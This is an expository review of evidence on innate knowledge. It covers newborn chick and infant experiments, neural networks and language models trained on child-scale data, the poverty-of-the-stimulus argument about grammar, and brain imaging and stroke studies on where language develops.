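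Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2026), in *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion*, looked for cells that might produce this preference. They recorded 213 neurons in the nidopallium, a bird brain region that combines information from several senses. Forty responded differently to upward and downward movement, and 31 of those preferred upward. The activity of these cells also predicted how the birds moved their heads while they watched. But the 40 cells came from only two chicks, both a week old. Although the chicks had seen only still discs in training, they had had a week to see other things move. The behaviour of newly hatched chicks is therefore better evidence that the preference is innate than these recordings are.

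These experiments show what knowledge a genome can specify, but not where in the brain mammals hold such knowledge. Birds process sights and sounds in clusters of cells that are laid out very differently from the six-layered neocortex, even where their connections resemble those of the cortex. An equivalent human bias might depend on the neocortex, on structures beneath it, or on both. Humans may also lack some of these biases. A chick must find and follow its mother within hours of hatching, but natural selection would favor the same knowledge less strongly in human babies, who cannot move around.

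### A prediction that failed

Newborn animals don't show every bias that seems plausible. Animals usually move with the same end forward, so Rosa-Salva and colleagues predicted that chicks hatched in darkness would prefer a rectangle that kept the same end forward to one whose leading end changed partway along its path. They tested 200 chicks. The males showed no preference, and the females preferred the rectangle whose leading end changed, with 62 approaching it first and 32 approaching the other.

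The researchers wondered whether the changing rectangle resembled a walking foot. If so, turning the display upside down should have weakened its appeal, because chicks lose some of their responses to walking movements when these are inverted. In a second experiment, which used the upside-down display, 27 females approached the changing rectangle first and 23 the other, but their behaviour did not differ significantly from that of females who saw it upright.

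Chicks may like variable behaviour, or they may approach an animal that moves strangely to inspect it. The second explanation would count a failed prediction as evidence for the expectation being tested. Rosa-Salva and colleagues acknowledge that it would have no predictive value until someone can specify when chicks approach what they expect and when they approach what they don't. Experiments on how long infants look have the same problem.

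### Do infants prefer helpers?

Some researchers have claimed that infants also begin with moral judgements. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character that repeatedly failed to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the infants were allowed to reach for either the second or the third, 26 of 28 chose the helper.

Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. The helper was preferred by 49.34 per cent. In a non-social comparison, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85 per cent preferred the character that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ significantly from chance or from each other.

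If about half of the infants were in each condition, each percentage is accurate to within about six points. The study could therefore have missed a slight preference, but not one nearly as large as the one originally reported. It also doesn't show whether the preference develops later or appears in other tasks. Excluding 451 infants is another limitation, because infants who complete a task may differ from those who don't.

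This result counts against an innate preference for helpers, which is not one of Spelke's six systems. Spelke had already argued that infants learn to make moral judgements. A person who pushes someone uphill may be helping or just clearing the path, and infants cannot easily tell these intentions apart using core knowledge, which builds on perception. The result bears only indirectly on the agent and social systems, because an infant could understand a character's goal without liking whoever helps it, and it does not bear directly on the systems for objects, places, number or forms. It is also a reason for caution about any striking infant result based on a few dozen babies.

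### What the word "innate" leaves unexplained

In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) accept that Spelke has assembled impressive evidence, but object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution does not explain how it develops in each child. A full explanation would have to describe how genes, cells and surroundings produce a brain that can track a hidden object.

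Spelke's reply is mostly about standards of evidence. Moore and Lewkowicz want researchers to treat every kind of stimulation as potentially important until an experiment rules it out. She answers that no experiment could rule out every kind, since even an animal in the dark is stimulated by its own heartbeat. She also rejects their definition of learning as any functional change that results from experience, because it would count the effects of a concussion from a fall as learning.

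Spelke is right that an experiment need only exclude reasonable alternatives. For example, chicks hatched in the dark can tell 4 dots from 12, and it is hard to see how a heartbeat could have taught them to. But this defends the claim that the knowledge is innate without explaining how it develops. Biologists can trace part of the process that leads from a protein gradient to a map of the whiskers in the cortex, but nobody has a comparable account for knowledge of objects or number. Spelke suspects that the most important experiences before birth are ones the core systems generate themselves. If so, some core knowledge may be learned without input from the outside world.

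### Machines raised like chicks

Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether a general learner could acquire the same abilities from the same experience. The animal data come from chicks that Justin Wood raised for a week with a single object, which they saw turning through only 60 degrees. In the second week, they could usually tell it from a different object when they saw it from 11 new ranges of viewpoint.

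Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a virtual copy of the chick's chamber and recorded 80,000 images from a camera moving through it. At ten images a second, this is a little over two hours of viewing. They used the images to train vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to pictures. One version learned to give similar codes to views that followed one another closely. In simplified notation, its cost for each image was

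L = −log[(exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ)]

where s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the image's code is to the codes of the next two images, the sum covers all the other images in the batch, and τ is 0.5. Suppose that there are ten unrelated images, each with a similarity of 0. If s₁ and s₂ are both 0.1, the cost is about 1.6. If they rise to 0.9, it falls to about 0.6. Because successive views usually show the same object, the network learns features that stay the same as the object turns.

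The networks matched or exceeded the chicks' accuracy, with no built-in knowledge of objects. However, the researchers read out the networks' answers with a simple classifier trained on labelled images of both objects, and chicks get no such labels. The classifier still did as well as the chicks when its labelled images covered only one range of viewpoints, and a version without any labels performed above chance.

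A chick also does more than recognise objects. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, put simulated animals in the virtual chamber and let them learn to move. All the chicks imprinted on their object, but only 37 per cent of the simulated animals did. In the recognition test, 87 per cent of the chicks recognised the object from new views, compared with 5 per cent of the simulated animals.

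The machines' rewards may explain much of this gap. All three learning methods that Pak and colleagues tried rewarded novelty, whereas an imprinted chick seeks out what is familiar. A chick may therefore combine general visual learning with an innate drive to stay near the first suitable object it sees. This is close to Byrnes's picture, in which other parts of the brain steer a learning system.

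### Video models and hidden objects

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the logic of the drawbridge experiment to V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting an abstract code for hidden parts of videos instead of their exact pixels. The researchers showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured "surprise" as the distance between the code it predicted and the code of what appeared. The model passed if this distance was greater for the impossible video.

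V-JEPA was correct on 98 per cent of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, which tests whether objects persist, move continuously and keep their shape. Untrained networks scored near chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. But on other benchmarks, V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions. The drawbridge experiment tests solidity as well as the persistence of hidden objects.

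Later studies used harder tests or video from cameras that children wore on their heads. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on such video and tested it on IntPhys 2, which is more realistic than the original IntPhys. Random guessing scores 50 per cent on both versions. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, designed a model called BabyZWM and tested it on short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects.

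| Model | Training video | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | A large mixture of natural videos | IntPhys | 98% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | IntPhys | Over 70% on each property |
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from three children | IntPhys 2 | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours of mixed video | IntPhys 2 | 52% |
| BabyZWM | 868 hours from 34 children | Hands moving objects | Near 100% in most categories |

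People score about 96 per cent on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA's failure there cannot be due only to the children's videos, since a model trained on thousands of times more video did hardly better. BabyZWM did about as well on most tasks after training on 132 hours of video from just one child. But its test did not include hidden objects, because the model compares only two moments less than half a second apart.

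A model can also score well while lacking a basic ability. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), Xie and Alanwar hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2 and checked whether the model's prediction for the hidden region was closer to a scene with the ball or to one without it. The highest-scoring model, which got 84 per cent on IntPhys, kept the ball in 92 per cent of its predictions at first, but in none about a quarter of a second later. Extra training with balls in boxes taught it to keep a boxed ball in its predictions and raised its IntPhys score to 93 per cent. Extra training without boxes also raised the score, but did not teach it to keep a boxed ball in its predictions.

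The failure is not inevitable, since the same model kept track of the ball for about a second when the researchers hid most of the rest of the scene as well, and other training methods also helped. But the failure shows that a system can pass a test of surprise without reliably representing what is out of sight. This makes the evidence from infants' reaching more important.

### What a successful learner proves

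If a neural network acquires an ability without built-in core knowledge, its training data contained enough information for that kind of learner. This undermines any argument that the ability must be innate because it can't be learned. It does not show that infants learn the ability, since they could still have it innately.

We can learn much about infants from the comparison only if the machine's experience matches theirs. In one experiment, Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA only 128 hours of unique video but replayed it until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years, so it saw each hour about 2,000 times. Aw and colleagues came closer to a child's experience by training one version of their model on a single pass through one child's recordings, in order of age, with little loss of performance. But that child was 9 to 30 months old during the recordings, and the infants in the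 drawbridge experiment already showed the ability at five months.

The learner's design matters as much as its data. BabyZWM is given one frame in full and only a tenth of the next, so it has to work out how things have moved. Versions that hid equal shares of both frames did much worse. Its designers also wrote the procedures that extract objects and depth from its predictions. Aw and colleagues call this "architectural nativism", because the architecture, the learning algorithm and these procedures are innate while the content is learned. BabyZWM is a serious alternative to innate knowledge of objects, but it still has a lot built in.

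A model's failure proves even less. V-JEPA's poor results with children's videos might mean that infants have innate knowledge, but could equally mean that infants have a better learning algorithm or also learn by touching and moving things.

None of these machines reproduces what the dark-hatched chicks did. A network given the same visual experience would receive no images before the test, so it would have to tell a changing number of dots from a constant one on first sight. It could do so only if its architecture or starting weights provided the ability, or if it had already trained on activity it generated itself.

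## Can grammar be learned from what children hear?

Grammar is not among Spelke's six systems of core knowledge, but Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children are born knowing its basic principles. His best-known argument, the poverty of the stimulus, is that children know more about grammar than they could learn from the speech they hear. Language models have no grammar built in and now write fluently, so general learning can pick up much of grammar from enough text. Similar networks trained on only as much language as a child hears learn some of the disputed rules, but do little better than guessing on the most famous one.

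### The argument

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. A child has to find the right grammatical rules among many possible ones.
2. The speech a child hears is limited and sometimes misleading, and it fits several sets of rules.
3. Children reliably arrive at the right rules anyway.
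4. A general learning procedure could not reliably do this from the same speech.
5. Children must therefore have innate biases that are specific to language.

The argument is stronger because adults seldom correct children's grammar. Children hear plenty of sentences, but they get almost no evidence about which sentences are impossible.

The standard example concerns yes-or-no questions. A child who hears "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?" could infer either of two rules:

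- Word-order rule: move the first "is" to the front.
- Structural rule: move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

Both rules work for short sentences, but they give different results for "The man who is tall is happy". The word-order rule produces "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker would say. The structural rule produces the correct question, "Is the man who is tall happy?" To use it, a child has to treat "the man who is tall" as a single unit, although nothing in the string of words marks where that unit ends.

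The word-order rule looks simpler because it requires no knowledge of phrases. Only longer questions could show a child that the rule is wrong, and Chomsky claimed that a person might go through much or all of life without hearing one. He concluded that children are born expecting grammar to depend on structure, so they never consider the word-order rule.

### What children say

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested this with 30 children aged three to five. One experimenter operated a doll of the *Star Wars* character Jabba the Hutt, and another gave the child instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". Each child had six such questions to ask.

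Of the children's 168 questions, 67 (40 per cent) were ungrammatical. In the younger half of the group, 62 per cent were. But none of the mistakes was the one that the word-order rule predicts. In 39 of them the child used an extra verb, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" In another 15 the child broke off and started again, as in "Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?"

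These children made no word-order errors, which is good evidence that they were not following the word-order rule. But they could have avoided such errors without knowing the structural rule. The word-order rule produces unusual word pairs, such as "who tall" or "who smoking". A child who had noticed only that a verb usually follows "who" would avoid these pairs, and simple neural networks can avoid them for the same reason.

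Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint*, report later experiments in which children occasionally made the error that Crain and Nakayama never heard. The pattern of extra verbs also suggested that children were sensitive to which words usually occur together. Rare errors might be slips of the tongue, so they do not refute an innate constraint, but they contradict the earlier finding that children never make this mistake.

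### Do children hear the decisive questions?

In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) looked for the questions Chomsky had said were rare. They found one among the first 15 questions in a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, and others in an Oscar Wilde play and a television comedy. They also found three in a recording of adults talking to a girl who had just turned two, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?"

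They then estimated how many such questions a child might hear. Betty Hart and Todd Risley had recorded American families and calculated that a child hears between 10 and 30 million words by age three, depending on the family's social class. At four words per utterance, 10 million words make 2.5 million utterances, of which about 30 per cent, or 750,000, are questions. If 1 per cent of these are of the decisive kind, even a child who hears only 10 million words hears 7,500 of them.

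The 1 per cent figure is the weak point in this calculation because it came from a preliminary search. It also depends on which questions count as examples. All three questions to the two-year-old began with "where", so they could teach her about yes-or-no questions only if she already treated the two types as following one rule. In 2004, the psychologist Brian MacWhinney searched about three million utterances addressed to children and found a single example.

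Replying to Pullum and Scholz in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Legate and Yang (2002) accepted that decisive sentences exist but argued that there are too few to learn from. According to Yang and colleagues, Legate and Yang put the share at less than 0.1 per cent of the sentences children hear, which would still be up to 2,500 examples in 2.5 million utterances. A count of sentences cannot settle whether this is enough, because that depends on the learner. Pullum and Scholz argued that linguists had not shown that children need more than speech to learn grammar, but they did not claim to have shown that speech alone is enough.

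The linguist Robert Freidin raised a separate problem that more examples may not solve. Hearing "Is the man who is tall happy?" shows a child that this form is allowed, but not that "Is the man who tall is happy?" is forbidden. The child might conclude that either "is" can move to the front.

### A general learner that chooses phrases

Statistical learning offers a way round Freidin's difficulty. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, studied an ideal learner that compares whole grammars using Bayes' rule:

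P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G)

Here G is a grammar and D is the speech the learner has heard. The learner favours grammars that make this speech probable, P(D | G), and that were plausible to begin with, P(G). Suppose a strict grammar allows only the correct form of a complex question, while a permissive one also allows an incorrect form, with equal probability. Each correct question is then twice as probable under the strict grammar. After ten correct questions and no incorrect ones, the evidence favours the strict grammar by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, so the learner has in effect discovered that the other form is wrong without being corrected.

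Perfors and colleagues gave their learner real speech to children and found that it could choose a grammar built from nested phrases over one without them, with no built-in preference for phrases. A single word-order rule may be simpler than a single structural rule, but a child has to learn a whole grammar. The same noun phrase can appear at the start of a sentence, at the end or after a preposition, so even sentences that aren't questions are evidence for phrases. A learner that has already adopted phrases has much less reason to consider the word-order rule.

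This is a strong reply to the claim that children need innate knowledge of language to learn that sentences are built from phrases. Perfors and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Their learner could represent phrase-based grammars from the start, and they did not try to explain how children learn the question rule itself. An ideal learner also makes calculations that a child's brain might not be able to make.

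According to a University of Maryland summary, *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011), by Berwick, Pietroski, Chomsky and colleagues, maintains that the original argument still supports innate, structure-dependent limits on the grammars people acquire. *Poverty of the stimulus* (2012), a post on a mathematical linguistics blog, explains the paper's objection that recent models, including the one by Perfors and colleagues, deal only with strings of words.

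A model that only sorts grammatical strings of words from ungrammatical ones does not explain everything English speakers know about a sentence. They know which word comes first in "Can birds that fly swim?", and they also know that it asks whether birds that fly can swim. It cannot mean "Do birds that can fly swim?", although that would be a sensible question. This limitation does not establish that children could not learn such facts, because they usually hear speech in situations that help to show what it means.

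### Language models and a child's share of words

Language models make it possible to test a general learner on actual text. Researchers usually give the model two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect and check which it finds less surprising. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = P(sentence)^(−1/n)

where n is the number of words or word pieces. If a model gives every word in a sentence a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

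Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy used tests of this kind to study islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not, because "who" would have to come from inside the phrase "after seeing". Yang and colleagues report that Wilcox's team found trained models sensitive to many such limits. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir objected that the models missed known exceptions. For instance, in "Which report did he file without reading?", "reading" can lack an object because "file" lacks one too.

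The objection matters because these models had far more text than a child gets. If they still missed the exceptions, that is some evidence that learners of that type have trouble learning them from text. But other general learners, including larger models, may succeed.

Ordinary large models train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), so a fair comparison with children needs much smaller training sets. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits models to 10 or 100 million words. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, kept both limits for this year's English tracks and added a track that includes Dutch and Chinese. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that the limits apply to the amount of text, not to how often a model reads it.

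| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Child by age three | 10 to 30 million |
| Child by age five | 6 to 60 million, depending on the study |
| Networks trained by Yang and colleagues | 10 to 100 million |
| BabyLM, smaller English track | 10 million, read up to ten times |
| BabyLM, larger English track | 100 million, read up to ten times |
| Typical large language model | Trillions |

BabyLM models learn a good deal of grammar. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes two models that learn how to divide words into pieces as they train. In the 100-million-word track, both scored 78 per cent on BLiMP, a broad grammar test that uses paired sentences, compared with 75 per cent for the organisers' GPT-2 model. But they trained on the text ten times, for a total of a billion words, many times what a five-year-old has heard. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) also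 notes that the BabyLM rules don't restrict computing power.

BLiMP covers grammar in general, whereas the poverty of the stimulus argument concerns particular rules for which evidence is scarce. Yang and colleagues built a test of four such rules, which cover questions, islands, reflexives (in "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" can only refer to the girl) and "wanna" (people say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"). About three quarters of the text in the smaller training sets was speech. The researchers also removed from the sets of up to 50 million words every sentence they counted as direct evidence for the rules.

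The table gives the percentage of pairs that their transformers got right. The last column is for the original GPT-2, which trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

| Rule | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words, nothing removed | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 82 | 95 |
| Questions | 56 | 54 | 52 | 79 |
| Reflexives | 53 | 65 | 73 | 78 |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 85 | 92 | 44 |

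The networks clearly learned something about islands and "wanna" without direct evidence, which counts against the claim that nobody could learn such rules from indirect evidence. But Yang and colleagues note that models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two kinds of island in another study with stricter tests.

The transformer did much worse on question formation. After training on 10 million words it scored above chance, but a crude model that uses only the previous four words scored higher, at 61 per cent, so the transformer's small advantage over guessing is little evidence that it had learned a structural rule. Neither training on ten times as much text nor leaving in the decisive sentences, about one in 450, helped. Pullum and Scholz may be right that children hear thousands of decisive questions, but this kind of learner made almost no use of them.

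Children seem to do better than the networks after hearing less language. Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly, since a child who has to produce a whole question faces a harder task than a network choosing between two. A child also hears tone of voice and can see what people are talking about, although vision isn't essential, because blind children acquire language too. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored above 90 per cent on every part of the test, so networks of this general kind can learn all four distinctions, but they seem to need far more text than children do.

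If children are born with a preference for structure, giving a network a similar preference might close the gap. Yang and colleagues tried three ways with 10 million words. They trained one network on nested brackets before any English, guided another's attention with diagrams of sentence structure, and initially focused a third's attention on nearby words, to resemble a child with a short memory. All three changes improved the networks' grammar in general, but none consistently helped with the four disputed rules. Human efficiency may therefore depend on some other bias or on a better way of learning.

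### Can models learn impossible languages?

Another objection is that language models learn too much. Every known human language builds its grammar from phrases, and none has a rule such as "put the negative after the third word". Linguists call invented languages with such rules impossible. If a model learns these as easily as English, its success with English may reveal little about how children learn.

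In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words, and others moved a verb's ending a fixed distance along the sentence. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) cites this among several results that favour real languages, and argues that models can help find the biases behind human learning. Models offer a rare way to experiment, because researchers could not ethically raise a child on an impossible language.

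But some impossible languages are harder for any learner. There are 3,628,800 ways to arrange ten different words, so a random shuffle can add up to 22 bits of unpredictability to a ten-word sentence. No model could remove that, whatever its biases. Reversal is a fairer test because it destroys no information. For a two-word sentence,

P(a) × P(b | a) = P(b) × P(a | b)

and the same holds for longer sentences. A perfect predictor would therefore do equally well in both directions, and any difference must come from the model or its training.

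*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) disputes the earlier results, arguing that the impossible languages that were hard for models to learn were more complex or random, and that models learned several others almost as easily as English.

Comparisons across many languages also weaken the 2024 result. *Anything Goes* (2025) found no clean division between real languages as a group and impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the 2024 method to more languages and found that the results for each real language were much like those for its impossible variants, and that the models often preferred the variants.

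In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), small GPT-2 models finished with an average prediction error of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), however, found that the gap narrows as models grow. Its larger models efficiently learned languages that preserved the meaning of the text, including fully reversed text, and in some cases learned them more efficiently than natural language.

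The results are compatible if small networks have a modest bias toward natural word order that larger ones can overcome. That bias does not closely match the boundary between possible and impossible human languages, so transformers are doubtful models of how children choose among grammars, though they can still show how much information is in the speech children hear. Children also need not have a bias specific to language, because a general property of the human brain, such as limited memory for exact word positions, could rule out the same languages.

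### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People have drawn three conclusions from the poverty of the stimulus, and the evidence supports them to very different degrees.

- Children need some bias: This is secure, because any finite set of sentences fits many grammars. Perfors and colleagues accept it as readily as Chomsky does.
- The bias is specific to language: The evidence does not establish this. Perfors and colleagues' learner found phrases without such a bias, and transformers, which also learn from images, pick up some of the disputed rules. But networks learn less efficiently than children and barely learn question formation from a child's share of words, so an innate bias towards certain grammars remains possible.
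- The bias is in the neocortex: None of this evidence reaches that far, because it consists of children's sentences, counts of speech and tests on software.

Even if children have a bias specific to language, grammar may not need its own learning rule, because cortical areas that share a rule can still differ in their connections and cost functions.

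## Is any part of the cortex built for language?

In most adults, language depends on a particular set of areas in the left hemisphere. People who lose those areas to a stroke around birth usually develop language anyway, in the right hemisphere, so that hemisphere can also learn grammar. But language almost always develops in the areas that mirror its usual place, even when other cortex is free. These two parts of the cortex must have some advantage for language. It could be a circuit that evolved for language, or just a set of connections that lets ordinary cortex learn it.

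### The adult language network

Researchers find language areas by comparing brain responses to meaningful speech or text with responses to similar material that makes no sense. Ozernov-Palchik, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, played people short stories and similar sounds they could not understand, such as reversed speech. They looked for the areas separately in each person, because the exact locations vary and averaging across people blurs them. In most people, the areas that respond more to the stories are in the left frontal and temporal lobes. This core network responds to language in any form, including speech, print and braille, according to *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions*. Speech sounds activate separate areas on both sides of the brain,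 whether or not the sounds mean anything.

Some language areas lie next to the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas in both hemispheres that supports attention, working memory and other general abilities. The language areas and this network are especially close in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that many textbooks associate with grammar. *Functional specialization for language processing in inferior frontal regions during early childhood* explains that Broca's area contains one region selective for language and another that takes part in many kinds of demanding tasks. Activity in Broca's area therefore doesn't by itself show that someone is processing language.

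Forkel and Hagoort (2024) argue in *Redefining language networks* that no single cortical area can fully account for language, which depends on widespread networks that include structures beneath the cortex. This is a good reason not to look for one "grammar area", but some parts of a widespread network could still have evolved for language.

### Built for language or well placed to learn it

The language network is selective for language and lies in much the same place in most people, but the word area shows that neither fact proves the network is built for language. A region would be built for language if it had some property, such as a local circuit, learning rule or cost function, that evolved because it helps with language. It should then learn language better than other cortex with the same connections and experience. If other cortex would do equally well, the region is only well placed.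 Swapping two patches of cortex in a newborn would be the decisive test, but nobody can do that to a human. The available evidence is less direct and concerns how early the network appears, which areas take over language after damage, and whether language areas respond differently to human grammar than to invented rules.

The language network's layout is weak evidence that its location depends on useful connections rather than circuits built for language. *Situating the left-lateralized language network* found that its regions are arranged like those of neighbouring networks, including those for remembering events and thinking about other people's minds. A single developmental process might produce all of these networks, with language developing in the one whose connections suit it best. However, networks with the same layout could still have different circuits.

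Deaf signers use largely the same language areas as hearing speakers, so the language network's location can't be explained just by good connections to the ears and the voice. *Restricted language access during childhood affects adult brain structure* found that limited access to language in childhood had altered two left-hemisphere regions in deaf signers, one in Broca's area and one in the temporal lobe. Both regions are important for spoken and signed language. Signers who had started learning American Sign Language later were also less accurate at judging grammar, with a correlation of −0.65. So the network needs early access to language, but not sound, to develop normally.

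### Speech before and after birth

Newborns' brains respond to speech within days of birth, though findings differ on which hemisphere responds more. In an experiment described by HealthDay, researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 14 sleeping babies, two to five days old, while playing recordings of women reading children's stories. Blood flow in the left hemisphere increased when the recordings played normally, but not when they played backwards. *Neural language networks at birth* (2011) reports that speech activated both hemispheres in two-day-olds, with a stronger response in the right auditory cortex, and that connections within each hemisphere were still immature.

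In *Neural specialization for speech in the first months of life*, Shultz, Vouloumanos and colleagues (2014) used fMRI to scan 24 sleeping infants aged about one to four months. They played Japanese words, which none of the infants had heard before, and other sounds made by people or animals, including laughter, coughs, footsteps and rhesus monkey calls. Parts of the left temporal and frontal lobes responded more to the words. Over these months the temporal region became more selective because its response to the other sounds declined.

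All of these infants had already heard speech. The auditory system starts working between the 18th and 24th weeks of pregnancy, according to *Understanding variability in full-term newborns' fNIRS data*, so a baby born at 40 weeks has been hearing muffled speech for about four or five months. *Rapid learning of a phonemic discrimination in the first hours of life* reports that newborns can also learn to distinguish speech sounds within hours of birth.

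The earliest evidence comes from babies born very prematurely. *Building an Asymmetrical Brain* describes a study that tested them 28 to 30 weeks after the start of pregnancy. When speech changed in a way that matters for language, the rear of the temporal lobe responded faster and for longer on the left than on the right. The left frontal lobe responded to this change but not to a non-linguistic one. These babies had been able to hear for at most 12 weeks, so the left-side bias for some speech sounds probably does not depend on much experience.

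But this evidence is about sounds rather than grammar. Infants only begin to connect common words with meanings at about six months. If the left hemisphere were slightly better at following rapid changes in sound, it would respond early to speech without being built for language, although that alone would not explain why sign language also relies more on the left hemisphere.

### Left-sided dominance by age two or three

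In *The emergence of the language system in the toddler brain*, Olson, Chen and colleagues (2026) scanned awake children who were learning to talk. The children watched clips of *Sesame Street* puppets speaking English, with the voices either normal or reversed. Of the 89 toddlers, only 29, aged 19 to 36 months, kept still long enough to provide usable data.

Areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes responded more to normal speech. The researchers measured how one-sided this response was with a laterality index,

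LI = (L − R) / (L + R)

where L and R are the numbers of voxels that respond to language on each side. The toddlers averaged 0.25, which corresponds to five voxels on the left for every three on the right, and a comparison group of adults averaged 0.23. The toddlers' response was much weaker than the adults', and their individual scores were not consistent from one run of the task to the next. The group average is reasonable evidence of an early left-sided bias, but the study cannot say how strong the bias was in any one child.

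Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 273 children aged 4 to 16 and 107 adults. In children aged 4 to 6, language responses already favoured the left hemisphere as strongly as in adults. The responses and the links between language areas grew stronger until late childhood.

Earlier studies had found that young children used both hemispheres more equally. In one, by Olulade and colleagues, children judged whether sentences were true, while in the control task they only listened for a beep. Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues argue that judging sentences is harder for young children and so recruits the multiple demand network, which is active on both sides. When they reanalysed those data using narrower language regions and standard measures, even the youngest children strongly favoured the left. This explanation is convincing, but we still don't know what happens before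 about 19 months, when children understand few words.

### Language after a stroke at birth

A stroke in the left hemisphere often leaves adults with lasting language problems. Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, studied the effects of much earlier damage in 15 people who had a left-hemisphere stroke around birth. The strokes had damaged at least a third of the cortex supplied by the artery that serves the usual language areas. The participants were 9 to 26 years old when studied, and 12 of their healthy siblings served as a comparison group.

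In the scanner, participants judged sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant". The healthy siblings all used mainly the left hemisphere. Fourteen of the 15 people with strokes used mainly the right, in frontal and temporal areas that roughly mirrored the usual left-hemisphere ones. The exception had one of the two smallest strokes.

They did as well as their siblings on language tests of word endings, passive sentences and complex grammar. They scored slightly lower only on a very easy comprehension test, at 98 per cent compared with 99.7 per cent for their siblings. The right hemisphere can therefore support normal grammar if language develops there early enough.

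The scans used the same kind of sentence and beep tasks as Olulade's study, so some of the activity may reflect general effort. But the multiple demand network is in the frontal and parietal lobes, so effort alone would not easily explain the strong response in the right temporal lobe.

Not everyone does so well after an early stroke. Makin and Krakauer point out that most patients have lifelong neurological disabilities, which may affect movement, thinking or behaviour. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* compared 23 people who had had strokes around birth, 16 of them on the left, with 33 controls. After adjustment for general intelligence, the stroke group scored about 0.8 standard deviations lower on language tests. Newport and colleagues had chosen participants with few other medical problems, and tests that made few demands on memory or problem-solving, so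 their results show what the right hemisphere can achieve in good conditions and may not apply to every patient.

### People born without left-hemisphere language areas

In 2022 Greta Tuckute and colleagues described EG, a right-handed woman who lacks most of her left temporal lobe, presumably since birth. Her language and other cognitive abilities are intact, and her cortical language network is in the right hemisphere. *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026) reports that her remaining left cortex does not respond to language. A left frontal lobe is therefore not enough to produce a left frontal language area, which may need signals from language areas in the neighboring temporal lobe.

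Wang and colleagues also studied C1, who was born without a left hemisphere and had no language or cognitive impairment when they scanned her at age 14. In both people, the right half of the cerebellum responded to language, although it normally exchanges signals with the left side of the neocortex. EG had a region there that was selective for language. The cerebellum has a very different structure from the neocortex, so a region can specialise in language without a special neocortical circuit. These two cases show that normal language is possible without the left hemisphere, but not how common such good outcomes are.

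### Removing a hemisphere later in childhood

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children who had their left hemisphere disconnected between the ages of four and eight. Rasmussen syndrome inflames one side of the brain, and four of the children had lost some language before the operation. Their comprehension scores returned to normal over the next three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing statements.

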